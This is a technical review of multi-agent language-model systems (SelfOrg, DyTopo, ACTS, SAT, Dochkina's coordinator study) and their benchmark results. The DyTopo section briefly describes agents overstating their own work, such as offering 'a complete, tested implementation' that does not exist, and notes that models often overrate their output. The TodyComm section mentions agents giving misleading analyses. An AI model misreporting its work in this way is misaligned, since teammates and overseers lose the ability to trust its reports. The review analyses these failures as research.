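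This does not follow from the assumptions. A counterexample has five answers, two of them correct. The correct pair has a cosine of 0.9, each pair of wrong answers 0.8, and each mixed pair 0.1, so the assumptions hold with α = 0.9 and β = 0.8. Summing an answer's similarities to all five answers, itself included, gives 1 + 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 2.2 for a correct answer and 1 + 2 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.8 for a wrong one, so the wrong answers rank highest. The proof treats β, an upper bound on the similarity between a correct and a wrong answer, as if it were also a lower bound.

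The conclusion holds if correct answers resemble wrong ones about as much as wrong ones resemble each other. In Tastan and colleagues' measurements the wrong answers were scattered, so cases like this one may be rare. Either way, the theory gives no guarantee when only one agent finds the right answer. That agent's answer will usually be far from the average, so SelfOrg will place the agent at the receiving end of the graph.

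### Why weak models gain most

Tastan and colleagues tested SelfOrg on mathematics, science and general knowledge. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over seven benchmarks for the smallest model and eight for the two large ones. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| System | How agents are linked | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
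| Single agent | No links | 41.2 | 66.8 | 67.8 |
| Single agent told to reason step by step | No links | 41.2 | 68.5 | 67.0 |
| AutoGen | Conversation | 18.9 | 65.6 | 66.3 |
| MacNet | Random graph | 36.6 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| DyLAN | A language model scores the agents | 37.8 | 62.8 | 66.3 |
| SelfOrg | Redrawn from the answers | 45.1 | 70.2 | 69.0 |

SelfOrg had the best average with every model. Its lead over the better single-agent score was 3.8 points with the smallest model, 1.7 with Llama and 1.1 with the largest Qwen. On AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra questions, it gained 8.3 points with a 3B model and 3.5 with a 32B model, but lost 0.4 with the 72B one. The gain shrank less consistently with model size on MMLU-Pro, where it stayed at about three points from 1.5B to 32B before falling to 0.6.

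SelfOrg helps strong models less because their remaining errors are less random. If four agents erred independently and every question were equally hard, at least two would be right 54% of the time with the weak model, which is right 41% of the time on its own, and 89% of the time with the strong model, which is right 67% of the time. SelfOrg reached 45% and 70%. The larger shortfall with the strong model suggests that its copies often all fail on the same questions. A weak model fails less consistently, so some of its attempts are often right, and the group can pick out the correct answer.

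A plain majority vote relies on the same fact. With the 1.5B model, one attempt scored 49.2% on MATH and 36.2% on GSM-Hard, a vote over several independent attempts scored 50.2% and 37.2%, and SelfOrg scored 52.4% and 38.0%. The links and extra rounds therefore add 2.2 points over the vote on MATH, but only 0.8 on GSM-Hard.

Redrawing the links adds little to SelfOrg's accuracy. Tastan and colleagues compared SelfOrg with a version that keeps the graph from the first round. Redrawing raised accuracy from 73.2% to 73.8% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 51.4% to 52.8% on MMLU. Across three runs on MMLU, SelfOrg's score had a standard deviation of 1.3 points, so both gains could be noise. They did not run the same agents on a fully connected graph.

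SelfOrg also uses a lot of tokens. Over the seven benchmarks, it used 36.6 million with the small model, compared with 55.1 million for DyLAN and about 19 million for MacNet. The token counts leave out the single agent, which makes one call, while SelfOrg can make 12 or more. Stopping early when all the answers were nearly identical saved 10–15% of the tokens that the agents wrote. Going from three agents to ten raised accuracy on AQUA-RAT from 53.5% to 59.8% but more than tripled token use.

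SelfOrg is good at reducing the influence of weak members. In a group of three 7B agents and one 1.5B agent, the small one had the lowest contribution in 68% of runs. But this does not make a mixed group better than its best member. Four agents running four different models scored 66.1% on AQUA-RAT, compared with 53.9% for picking one of the models at random for each question and 76.4% for Qwen alone. DEALS had the same problem with its mixed teams.

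### DyTopo: matching needs with offers

Two agents with similar answers may have little to teach each other, while a programmer and a tester need each other's work even though their messages are very different. *DyTopo* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore links agents by what they ask for.

A manager agent sets a goal for each round. Every worker then writes four things in one pass: a public message for the manager, a private message for other workers, a sentence about what it needs and a sentence about what it can provide. An embedding model turns the need of agent i into a vector q_i and the offer of agent j into a vector k_j. DyTopo opens a link from j to i if

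r_ij = cos(q_i, k_j) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the designer sets. Each worker receives private messages from at most three others, with the best match first. The messages arrive only after everyone has finished writing, so loops do no harm. The manager then reads the public messages, and either stops or sets the next goal.

Here is one round with invented scores. Three workers are writing a program. The Researcher offers a fast algorithm and needs to know the limits on the input. The Developer offers a draft of the code and needs an algorithm. The Tester offers test cases and needs code to check.

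| Receiver's need | Researcher's offer | Developer's offer | Tester's offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | – | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Developer | 0.58 | – | 0.36 |
| Tester | 0.19 | 0.71 | – |

With τ = 0.4, DyTopo opens two links, so the Developer receives the algorithm, the Tester receives the draft code, and the Researcher receives nothing. With τ = 0.3, the Tester's cases also go to the Developer and the Researcher. With τ = 0.6, only the draft code is sent. If the Tester then finds a bug, the Developer's next need will be for the failing case, its score with the Tester will rise, and a link will open from the Tester to the Developer.

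Lu and colleagues tested DyTopo with four models, from Llama-3-8B to GPT-oss-120B, on two programming and two mathematics benchmarks. It beat every baseline in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, leading the best baseline by 6.1 points on average. The accuracy figures here are averages over those 16 combinations, and the token counts are for one problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

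| System | Links | Accuracy (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one pass | None | 36.2 | 635 |
| Four agents, one round | None | 46.5 | 2,835 |
| Random graph | As many as DyTopo, placed at random | 50.3 | 15,783 |
| AgentScope | Fixed | 53.2 | 19,520 |
| DyTopo | Matched each round | 60.5 | 9,453 |

DyTopo's ten-point lead over the random graph, which has the same number of links, is the best evidence in this group of systems that the choice of partner matters. But the systems also stop at different times. In the token comparison, the random graph and AgentScope always ran for five rounds, while DyTopo's manager stopped after 2.6 on average. The early stop also explains DyTopo's token saving, since it used more tokens per round than the random graph (about 3,600 compared with 3,200).

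DyTopo's accuracy depends heavily on the threshold τ. On 100 competition problems from APPS, accuracy with the model MiMo-V2-Flash was 43.6% at τ = 0.1, where the group is nearly fully connected. It peaked at 49.8% at τ = 0.3 and fell to 34.5% at τ = 0.9, where few links are left. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, the peak was at τ = 0.4. The headline scores for this model match the peak on each benchmark, so Lu and colleagues seem to have picked τ using the test problems. At τ = 0.4, DyTopo would have scored 47.4% on APPS, below AgentScope's 48.4%.

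### Rules that do not learn

DyTopo's matching rule does not change from task to task. Fan, Tognoli and colleagues (2026) object in *TodyComm* that it does not learn from how the agents behave or whether the group succeeds. Even if the Tester's cases have been wrong ten times in a row, the Tester will still be the best match for any agent that asks for test cases.

A related weakness is that DyTopo does not check agents' descriptions of themselves. Lu and colleagues warn that misleading descriptions can send messages to the wrong agents and spread errors. Cosine similarity measures whether an offer is on the right topic, not how good it is. In the example above, suppose the Researcher has only a rough idea but offers "a complete, tested implementation". Its match with the Tester's need might rise from 0.19 to above the threshold, and the Tester would spend the round checking code that does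 not exist. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since language models often overrate their own work.

SelfOrg avoids this problem because it compares the answers themselves. But it doesn't store past results either, so an agent that confidently repeats a common mistake will keep scoring well.

TodyComm replaces the rule with a trained network. The network gives each agent a score c_i between 0 and 1, based on what the agent and its neighbours wrote in earlier rounds. The score estimates how useful the agent is to the conversation. TodyComm drops the agents with low scores, then ranks the possible links by c_i × c_j and adds them one at a time, skipping any that would create a loop or exceed an agent's limit on links. Fan and colleagues train the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on whether the final answer is right. They designed TodyComm for groups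 in which an agent may start giving misleading analyses partway through, and report that it beat fixed graphs on five benchmarks under those conditions. They did not test DyTopo against such agents.

### ACTS: learning partners from reward

ACTS also learns from results, and it adds the cost of talking to the reward. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Who Talks to Whom*, give each of three agents a role: one solves the problem independently, one builds on its teammates' suggestions, and one questions assumptions. The language model behind them stays unchanged. A small network attached to each agent picks one of six actions in every round:

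- stay off, which saves a model call
- answer alone
- send to everyone
- receive from everyone
- send to selected partners
- receive from selected partners

For the selective actions, the network scores each of the other agents from its role and the history so far, and keeps the partners whose score is above the average. In a group of three, each agent has two possible partners, so this rule keeps exactly one unless the scores tie. An agent that stays off or answers alone leaves the conversation for good, and the conversation ends when fewer than two remain. Another call to the language model, the "Final Decision Maker", then reads all the answers and gives a single answer.

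The training signal is a single reward for the whole team at the end of the task:

reward = w_task × score − w_tok × min(tokens/B, 1)

With invented weights of 1 and 0.2 and B = 10,000, a right answer that took 6,000 tokens earns 0.88, and a wrong one that took 2,000 earns −0.04. The difficulty is to work out which agent's choice of partners earned the reward. During training only, a central network sees the whole team and combines the agents' own estimates Q_i of how good their actions are:

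Q_tot = b + Σβ_i Q_i, with every β_i ≥ 0

The weight β_i depends on which agents link to agent i and which agents it links to. Training adjusts the network so that Q_tot predicts the reward. Because no weight is negative, an agent never lowers Q_tot by choosing the action it values most, so after training each agent can choose for itself. Li and colleagues trained the network for 50 episodes, with 15 example tasks per domain.

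The ACTS evaluation covers nine benchmarks and two models. The table gives average accuracy in percent and the number of tokens for one question from HotpotQA, where an answer requires facts from several documents.

| System | Links | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Tokens, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | None | 57.8 | 56.8 | 5,800 |
| LLM-Debate | Fixed | 59.0 | 54.9 | 14,100 |
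| LangGraph | Fixed | 65.0 | 61.3 | 16,400 |
| Guided Topology Diffusion | Drawn once per task | 62.8 | 63.0 | 12,100 |
| Agent Q-Mix | Trained modes, preset partner rules | 71.8 | 63.2 | 8,700 |
| ACTS | Trained modes and partners | 75.0 | 69.4 | 7,100 |

ACTS had the highest average accuracy of all the systems and used the fewest tokens of the multi-agent ones, though it still used 22–54% more than a single agent on the two benchmarks with published counts. Several of the test sets are small. With GPT-OSS-120B, ACTS beat Agent Q-Mix by one question out of 30 on each of three mathematics contests, and each of those questions changes the nine-benchmark average by 0.4 points.

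The most useful comparison for this topic replaces the learned partners with fixed ones based on role. Accuracy fell from 75.0% to 72.5% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 69.4% to 66.1% with DeepSeek, while token use rose by 36% and 54% respectively. Learned partners therefore helped even in a group of three. Li and colleagues also list a version of ACTS with the central network from Agent Q-Mix, but its scores match those of Agent Q-Mix to two decimal places with both models. The two are probably the same system, in which case this comparison does not isolate the effect of the new central network.

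ACTS also learned when agents should stay silent. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek, agents chose to stay silent in 4% of cases, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, in 21%. Communication helped a lot on HotpotQA and hardly at all on Humanity's Last Exam. Li and colleagues attribute the gains to agents holding complementary information, but on HotpotQA every agent receives the same question and documents. Only the role prompts, the messages and chance differ between agents, so the gains may come more from repeated attempts than from any division of knowledge.

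### Who draws the links

None of these systems is fully self-organising, because in all of them a program, not the agents' language model, draws the links.

| System | What the links depend on | What draws them | When | Agent with a central role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOrg | The agents' answers | Similarity rule | Every round | None |
| DyTopo | Stated needs and offers | Similarity rule with a threshold | Every round | Manager, which sets goals and stops the work |
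| ACTS | Roles and history | Trained network | Every round | Final Decision Maker |
| TodyComm | The agents' behaviour | Trained network | Every round | None that assigns work |
| Guided Topology Diffusion | The task | Trained generator | Before the work | – |
| Graph-GRPO | Results during training | Learned link weights | Before the work | – |

SelfOrg has no coordinator, and Tastan and colleagues write that each agent "effectively votes on who should influence it". But the agents only answer the question and cannot choose their partners. A program compares the answers, computes the average, breaks the loops and picks the winner, and it needs every agent's answer to do so. The debate system DySCo also uses a program to pick each agent's senders, based on scores.

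DyTopo's workers have more influence, since they can change their links by changing what they ask for. Their prompts let them name the role a private message is meant for, although the published algorithm delivers the message by similarity score. However, they work under a manager, so DyTopo is a centrally coordinated system with links that change.

ACTS comes closest to letting individual agents choose, because each agent has its own network and picks its own action. But the language model takes no part in the decision, and the network's scores depend on the internal states of all the other agents, so those states must be shared in every round. In AgentNet, by contrast, the language model inside each agent decides whether to keep a task or pass it on.

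The per-task designers choose the links themselves instead of leaving the choice to the agents. Guided Topology Diffusion generates a graph with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines it step by step, guided towards a balance of accuracy, cost and robustness. Graph-GRPO learns a weight for each possible link, using a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. According to Fan and colleagues, its weights do not depend on how the agents behave, and it covers only a single round of communication. Such designers can fit the graph to the task, but they cannot respond when an agent expected to be reliable gets the question wrong. In Li and colleagues' tests, Guided Topology Diffusion beat a single agent by five to six points. In Tastan and colleagues' tests with the 1.5B model, G-Designer, another per-task designer, scored 33.5%, eight points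 below a single agent.

All of these results come from small groups: up to ten agents for SelfOrg, four to six for DyTopo and three for ACTS. As published, ACTS identifies its agents with a code that has 16 slots, so a group of more than 16 agents would need a new network and new training. SelfOrg's rule would run at any size. In *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), a system that builds on it, each agent reads from the K highest-scoring agents ranked above it, and the paper proves that all messages then come from the top K agents. No agent has to read more than K messages, which avoids the coordinator's bottleneck. But with K = 2 and 256 agents, every message would come from the same two agents, and a mistake they shared would reach the whole group.

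## Self-Organizing Agent Teams: strategies learned from past collaborations

Self-Organizing Agent Teams (SAT) change what agents do in the conversation, such as who proposes, who checks, and in what order, whereas SelfOrg, DyTopo and ACTS change whose messages each agent reads. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) describes teams of three different language models. One of the three analyzes the team's earlier collaborations and writes strategies for working together, which the team then uses unchanged on new problems.

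An earlier paper, *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), shows why a team might need such strategies. In its experiments, four models discussed each question freely for four rounds and then voted. On Humanity's Last Exam, the teams got 28% right, although at least one member had the right answer on 47.5% of the questions. Telling the team which member was strongest on a question raised the score only to 36%. In transcripts from ranking tasks, the other members often responded to the expert's view with a compromise, which may partly explain the low scores. Pappu and El later worked on SAT.

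### How a strategy is written, tested and kept

A strategy is a script in plain English that divides a conversation into phases. For each phase, it specifies which members take part, how many rounds they speak, and whether information passes locally or is broadcast to everyone as a summary. It can also give a member a role for the whole conversation.

1. The search starts from a simple protocol. Each member solves the problem alone, the members read and revise each other's answers for two rounds, and then they vote.
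2. One member reads the records of past collaborations and writes new strategies.
3. The team tries these on the training problems, and the search archives the results problem by problem.
4. At the end, the search puts ten strategies into a permanent bank, using only evidence from the training problems.

On a new problem, the team runs the ten strategies. Each produces a certificate, which is an answer with its written reasoning. One member then acts as judge. The judge may reject a certificate only by naming a specific error in it, and may not solve the problem itself. If several certificates have no errors, the judge picks the most common answer among them.

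One strategy from the team that answers science questions works like this, in paraphrase:

1. Each member solves the problem alone and lists its main claims and evidence.
2. The members agree on a provisional answer and write down their disagreements, along with any well-supported claim that only one of them made.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash, as auditor, looks for good claims that the provisional answer left out. The other two members must respond to each with evidence.
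4. The team goes through the omitted claims again. It either builds each one into the answer or gives a scientific reason for rejecting it.

This targets the failure that Pappu and colleagues saw in free discussion. Other strategies exploit the tendencies of particular models. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes catches cases that the others miss, but it also makes mistakes. One mathematics strategy therefore has DeepSeek write out its full working, and then o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 recheck the disputed steps without DeepSeek.

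The two banks contain 61 phases in total. All three members take part in 59 of them, every phase lasts one round, and only one uses a summary. The strategies therefore differ almost entirely in their instructions, and the topology stays close to all-to-all. The self-organisation happens mostly in training, since the phases and roles are fixed in advance for a new problem. Members still make some choices, though. For example, one strategy asks them to propose different methods for the problem and divide them up.

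### Scores on mathematics and science

The mathematics team (o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3) learned its strategies on 15 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school contest. The researchers tested the team on the other 15 problems, two later years of the AIME, the harder HMMT contest and a set of physics questions. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

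| System | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2026 | Physics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest member, one attempt | 64.4 | 40.0 | 42.2 | 26.3 | 71.1 | 48.8 |
| Three-round debate | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.3 | 30.3 | 72.2 | 52.7 |
| Three copies of o3-mini with SAT's strategies | 66.7 | 46.7 | 60.0 | 36.4 | 70.2 | 56.0 |
| Mixture of Agents (several models answer, another merges) | 75.6 | 46.7 | 57.8 | 32.3 | 74.0 | 57.3 |
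| o3-mini alone, same strategies and compute | 74.0 | 43.3 | 68.5 | 39.4 | 68.4 | 58.7 |
| Perfect router | 73.3 | 51.1 | 57.8 | 36.4 | 76.6 | 59.0 |
| SAT | 84.7 | 60.8 | 71.2 | 39.4 | 77.2 | 66.7 |

The compute-matched baseline has o3-mini carry out every role and phase of each strategy by itself, on roughly the team's total budget.

Three copies of o3-mini did slightly worse than one o3-mini playing all the parts, while the mixed team did eight points better than the single model. This suggests that the gain depends on having members that make different mistakes. However, the mixed teams in DEALS and SelfOrg did little or no better than the strongest model.

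A second team, made up of Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned from 25 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. On 100 new GPQA questions, 100 from MMLU-Pro and 75 logic problems from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), it averaged 72.8%, against 65.9% for its strongest member. But Gemini alone reached 72.1% when given the same compute as the team, so there is little evidence that teamwork helped.

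### Why beating a perfect router matters

A perfect router is a hypothetical program that picks a correct answer whenever at least one team member produces one independently. Its score is therefore the share of problems that at least one member solves alone. *SEPAL* (2026) explains that a selector limited to the members' final answers cannot exceed this score, whatever its voting rule. Real routers do much worse because they must choose without being given the right answer. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol* (2026), routers that chose among collaboration protocols scored 18.5 to 28.9 points below a perfect choice made in hindsight.

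A perfect router always picks a correct answer if any team member gave one, so a team that beats it must have found some right answers that no member gave alone. Debate often adds little beyond selecting among members' answers. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li found that a plain majority vote over independent answers usually did about as well as debate.

On one HMMT problem, all three members first gave wrong answers, but their conversation produced the right one. The problem comes down to counting the divisors of 2⁴ × 3³ × 5² × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19 × 23. In the conversation, o3-mini found this factorisation but counted five primes that appear only once. DeepSeek pointed out that there are six, which gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2⁶ = 3,840, and Claude checked the other factors.

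SAT beat the router by 7.7 points on average and by 13.4 points on AIME 2026, or about four of the contest's 30 problems. But the router gets only one answer from each member, while SAT gets ten conversations per problem. Given the same compute as the team, o3-mini alone also beat the router on AIME 2026, by 10.7 points, so most of SAT's margin there could come from extra compute on each problem. The evidence for teamwork is stronger on AIME 2025, where o3-mini alone scored 7.8 points below the router and the team scored 9.7 above it.

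The experiments also leave the value of the learned strategies unclear. The search's starting protocol averaged 54.1% on the mathematics suite, but the researchers ran it only once per problem. They did not have the three models debate ten times and let the same judge choose among the results, so the 12.6-point gain could come from learning, from more attempts, or from the judge.

The judge also misses many correct answers. At least one of the team's certificates was correct on 75.2% of the mathematics and physics problems and 87.9% of the knowledge and logic problems, but the final scores were 66.7% and 72.8%. Some of the correct certificates on multiple-choice questions were probably lucky guesses.

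### When a group can recognise a right answer

Psychologists use a task's "demonstrability" to mean how well people can tell correct from incorrect reasoning on it. *The more the merrier?* (Amir et al., 2018) measured this with two kinds of puzzle on a network of points. In one, people had to find a closed loop that visits every point once. In the other, they had to find the winning move in Geography, a game in which two players take turns moving to unused points and whoever reaches a dead end loses. About 18% of people solved the hard version of each. Among those who failed, 88% accepted a correct loop when shown one, but only 36% accepted a correct Geography move. People can check a loop by tracing it, but to check a move they have to work through the opponent's possible replies.

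This affects whether adding members helps. Suppose a share s of a group can solve the problem and always judges answers correctly, while everyone else judges correctly with probability v. A randomly chosen member then judges correctly with probability

s + (1 − s)v

If this is above 0.5, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and below 0.5 it becomes less reliable. With s = 0.18, the turning point is v = 0.32/0.82 = 0.39. When Amir and colleagues simulated groups using the Geography results, performance peaked at 12 members and then fell. The simulated members judged answers without talking to each other.

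To measure demonstrability for SAT, the researchers took problems on which the team had produced both right and wrong certificates. They showed one of each to ten small models from outside the team and counted how often the models picked the right one. A score of 0.5 is chance. The table compares these scores with SAT's gains, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Demonstrability | Gain over strongest member | Gain over one model with the same compute |
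|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 0.687 | 29.0 | 2.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.559 | 20.8 | 17.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.550 | 20.3 | 10.7 |
| BBEH (logic) | 0.537 | 10.7 | 2.7 |
| GPQA | 0.534 | 7.3 | 1.0 |
| HMMT 2026 | 0.519 | 13.1 | 0.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.517 | 2.7 | −1.6 |
| TheoremQA (physics) | 0.423 | 6.1 | 8.8 |

Demonstrability was highest on AIME 2026, where a single check can often expose a mistake. One problem asked about arithmetic sequences that start at 4 and contain 24. Two members included sequences with negative steps. Claude pointed out that with a step of −1, 24 would be term −19, and both members corrected their answers. On the physics questions, the outside models picked the wrong certificate more often than the right one, presumably because a solution that starts from the wrong formula can look as tidy as a correct one.

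Spearman's correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. If d is the difference between a benchmark's two ranks and n is the number of benchmarks,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The three AIME contests are the top three in both rankings, in the same order, and the other benchmarks' ranks differ by one or two places. This gives Σd² = 8 and ρ = 1 − 48/504 = 0.90. Randomly paired rankings would agree this strongly about once in 200 times (p = 0.005).

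Eight points are enough to suggest a link but not to establish its cause, and these eight are not independent. Three are different years of the AIME contest, with the same team and strategies. The researchers found that the correlation holds when any one benchmark is left out, but without all three AIME contests it falls to 0.6 over five points, a value that chance would match or exceed about one time in three. The gain over the strongest member also includes the benefit of extra compute. Using SAT's gain over one model with the same compute instead lowers the correlation over all eight benchmarks to about 0.5, which is well within the range of chance. The researchers measured demonstrability only after the fact, so they did not test whether making reasoning easier to check would improve a team's results.

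*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that feedback matters. In its experiments, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 shared findings in a common directory, without roles or a coordinator. The agents played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules they had to discover and in which completing a level shows that an idea works. Five communicating agents solved one game in 65% of trials, while none of 64 solo attempts did. Across all 25 games, the teams solved 8.0%, against 2.2% for the best of five independent attempts, the score a perfect router over five copies would get. The teams used almost twice as many output tokens as the independent agents, but independent agents would have needed 4.9 times as many as the teams to match their score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks where feedback may not reliably rank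 partial solutions, two communicating agents did no better than two independent ones.

### Missing comparisons

SAT outperformed three fixed protocols on average: a vote among the members, three-round debate and Mixture of Agents. The researchers did not test any design with a central coordinator, such as Conductor, a trained controller that writes a workflow for each problem. They also did not test systems that optimise the links or routes between agents, such as GPTSwarm, AgentNet and OPTAGENT, though they discuss both kinds of system. The results therefore don't show whether SAT would beat a coordinator or a better communication graph.

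Each team also kept the same three members throughout training and testing, so the experiments didn't test larger groups or what happens when agents join, leave or fail. Replacing a member could make some strategies useless. For example, one of the mathematics strategies is to give less weight to agent 2, DeepSeek, if it keeps disagreeing with the others.

The team members are also old models. On Vals AI's *AIME leaderboard* (2026), the best single models scored 96–98% in April 2026, which leaves a team almost no room to improve. Organising work in phases can still help newer models on harder problems. In *The New Science of Managing Agents* (2026), Lattimer, Chong and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 research-level mathematics problems. Independent agents solved 35%, a team of four solved 57%, and a phased organisation, in which agents explore alternatives and a team checks each promising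 answer, solved 78%. The researchers designed the phases themselves, drawing on studies of human management.

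## Coordinator against self-chosen roles in a 25,000-task experiment

In March 2026, Dochkina published an experiment comparing self-organising agents with a central coordinator, the comparison missing for SAT. Groups of 4 to 256 agents worked under different protocols, which are rules for when agents act and what they see of each other's work. Agents that chose their own roles one after another did better than agents whose roles a coordinator had assigned. Agents that all chose at once did worst.

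Dochkina reports more than 25,000 task runs, but the paper's table of its three experiment series lists 20,810. The experiment covers eight models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, GigaChat 2 Max, DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. The published tables give quality scores for all but GPT-5.4, GPT-4o and GigaChat.

### Synthetic tasks and a model as judge

Dochkina generated the tasks artificially, at four levels of difficulty:

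- L1 tasks belong to one field and take three to five steps. An example is a security review of a software interface.
- L2 tasks combine two fields and take five to ten steps.
- L3 tasks span at least three fields, and their later phases depend on earlier ones. An example is planning a company's move to "zero trust" security, in which the network trusts no user or device by default.
- L4 tasks involve conflicting interests and incomplete information, and have no single right answer. In one, a chief executive, the lawyers and the finance chief disagree about resources.

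A separate language model judged each solution, giving 1 to 4 points each for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the total divided by 16, so it runs from 0.25 to 1.

Model judges can favour long answers, as Dochkina acknowledges. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this by adding harmless padding to answers. They measured a padding bias of 0.55 for the weakest judge and still about 0.13 for a stronger family of judges. They also found that replacing the judge can change a score even when the answers stay the same. Dochkina replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 for the third series, so scores from that series cannot be compared with earlier ones. Comparisons within a series always use one judge.

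### What each agent sees before it acts

The four protocols that Dochkina reports in detail differ mainly in the information an agent has when it starts work. The last column gives quality averaged over L3 and L4 tasks in a pilot with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents.

| Protocol | What an agent sees | Who picks the roles | Model calls for N agents | Pilot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The task and its assigned role | One agent, in advance | N + 1 | 0.640 |
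| Sequential | The task and the finished work of every earlier agent | Each agent, in turn | N | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | The task and the roles that all the agents intend to take | Each agent, all at once | 2N | 0.510 |
| Shared | The task and a record of roles from earlier tasks | Each agent, all at once | N | 0.503 |

Suppose four agents have to plan the zero-trust migration. Under Coordinator, one agent divides up the plan, and the others write their parts at the same time without seeing each other's work. Under Sequential, the first agent designs the network. The second reads that design and takes on staff logins, the third notices that nobody has covered the budget, and the fourth finds nothing missing and abstains.

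Under Broadcast, three of the four agents might announce that they will be the security architect. Each sees the clash, but they all reconsider at the same moment and may all switch to handling the budget. Under Shared, the agents cannot see these announcements. They know which roles the group used on earlier tasks, which tells them little about what the others will do on this one.

Shared, which gives agents the most freedom, scored lowest, though only 0.007 below Broadcast. Sequential scored 44% higher than Shared, a gap of 1.86 standard deviations, and 13% higher than Coordinator.

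Sequential has no central coordinator, but its topology is fixed. Each agent receives the work of all the agents before it, which makes a DAG with N(N − 1)/2 links, or 120 links for 16 agents. Agents choose their roles and whether to contribute, but not their place in the order or whose work they read, so only the division of labour is self-organising.

Dochkina also tested four protocols modelled on biology (Morphogenetic, Clonal, Stigmergic and Ripple) but left their results for a later paper. Stigmergy is coordination through traces left in the environment, as when ants follow scent trails, so the Stigmergic protocol may be the closest of the eight to a shared board. In Dochkina's early results, Ripple matched Sequential on adversarial tasks and let more agents work in parallel. Sequential is therefore the best of the four protocols with published scores, but may not be the best of all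 eight. Dochkina, the paper's only author, promises to release the code, prompts and data once the paper is accepted, so outside checks are limited for now.

### Why choosing at the same time fails

Dochkina blames Shared's low score on agents duplicating each other's roles, and other experiments make this plausible. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies of the same model play games where players do best by choosing different actions. Both copies had the same information and reasoned the same way, so they tended to pick the same action, even when they knew they were identical. In Sequential, agents act in a fixed order, which breaks this symmetry.

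Agents can also avoid duplicate work by agreeing before they act. In *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026), language models controlled simulated defenders that had to intercept intruders. When the defenders decided independently, at least two were committed to the same task in 68% of checks. When they first reached consensus over a perfect network, this happened in none of 2,035 checks. With limited radio range, it happened in 27% of checks for the consensus team and 48% for the independent team.

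The same study included a team with a central commander. Known intruders went unpursued 42% of the time with the independent team, 14% with the commander and 13% with the consensus team. The commander and consensus teams thus divided up the pursuit about equally well, and far better than the independent agents, which had no way to settle who does what.

Letting agents choose their own work can have disadvantages even when they can communicate. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents programming jobs with twenty subtasks each. The researchers assigned the subtasks in advance in one experiment and let the agents claim them while exchanging messages in the other.

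The median team with assigned subtasks worked 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, while the median self-claiming team worked only 0.88 times as fast. The self-claiming teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned subtasks. Their agents edited the same file simultaneously, overwrote teammates' files, and started writing functions before the code they depended on existed. The pattern held for all three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that produced Dochkina's best result.

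The one advantage of self-claiming was that faster agents could pick up unfinished work, which cut the typical wait for the slowest agent in a round from 2.6 to 1.4 seconds. Mieczkowski and colleagues knew beforehand which subtasks depended on which, so their assignments were probably better than those a coordinator could produce for an unfamiliar task.

### Does Sequential win because agents choose their roles?

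In the third series, Dochkina compared Sequential and Coordinator again with 16 agents, three newer models and 120 tasks per model. The second and third columns show scores for L3 tasks. The last column comes from a different test, with 32 agents working in structured topologies with assigned roles.

| Model | Sequential | Coordinator | Tokens, Sequential | Structured topologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
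| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.767 | 37,000 | 0.689 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.829 | 0.738 | 47,000 | 0.978 |
| GLM-5 | 0.800 | 0.713 | 57,000 | – |

On L3 tasks, Sequential led Coordinator by 12–14% with every model (p < 0.001 each time). This is the best-supported finding in the paper. For L4 tasks, Dochkina gives scores for Sequential, from 0.579 to 0.629, but none for Coordinator.

It is less clear why Sequential wins. Its agents pick their own roles, but they also read everything written before them, while the coordinator's workers see none of each other's work. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that researchers should separate coordination from access to information. Dochkina's comparison changes both at once. An experiment could separate them by keeping the same working order and access to earlier outputs, but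 having a coordinator assign the roles.

The coordinator in this experiment also does less than most. It writes one plan before the agents start and, judging by the N + 1 calls, never reads their results or corrects them. Yubin Kim and colleagues, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), allowed their coordinator up to five rounds and found that central and peer designs scored about the same on average.

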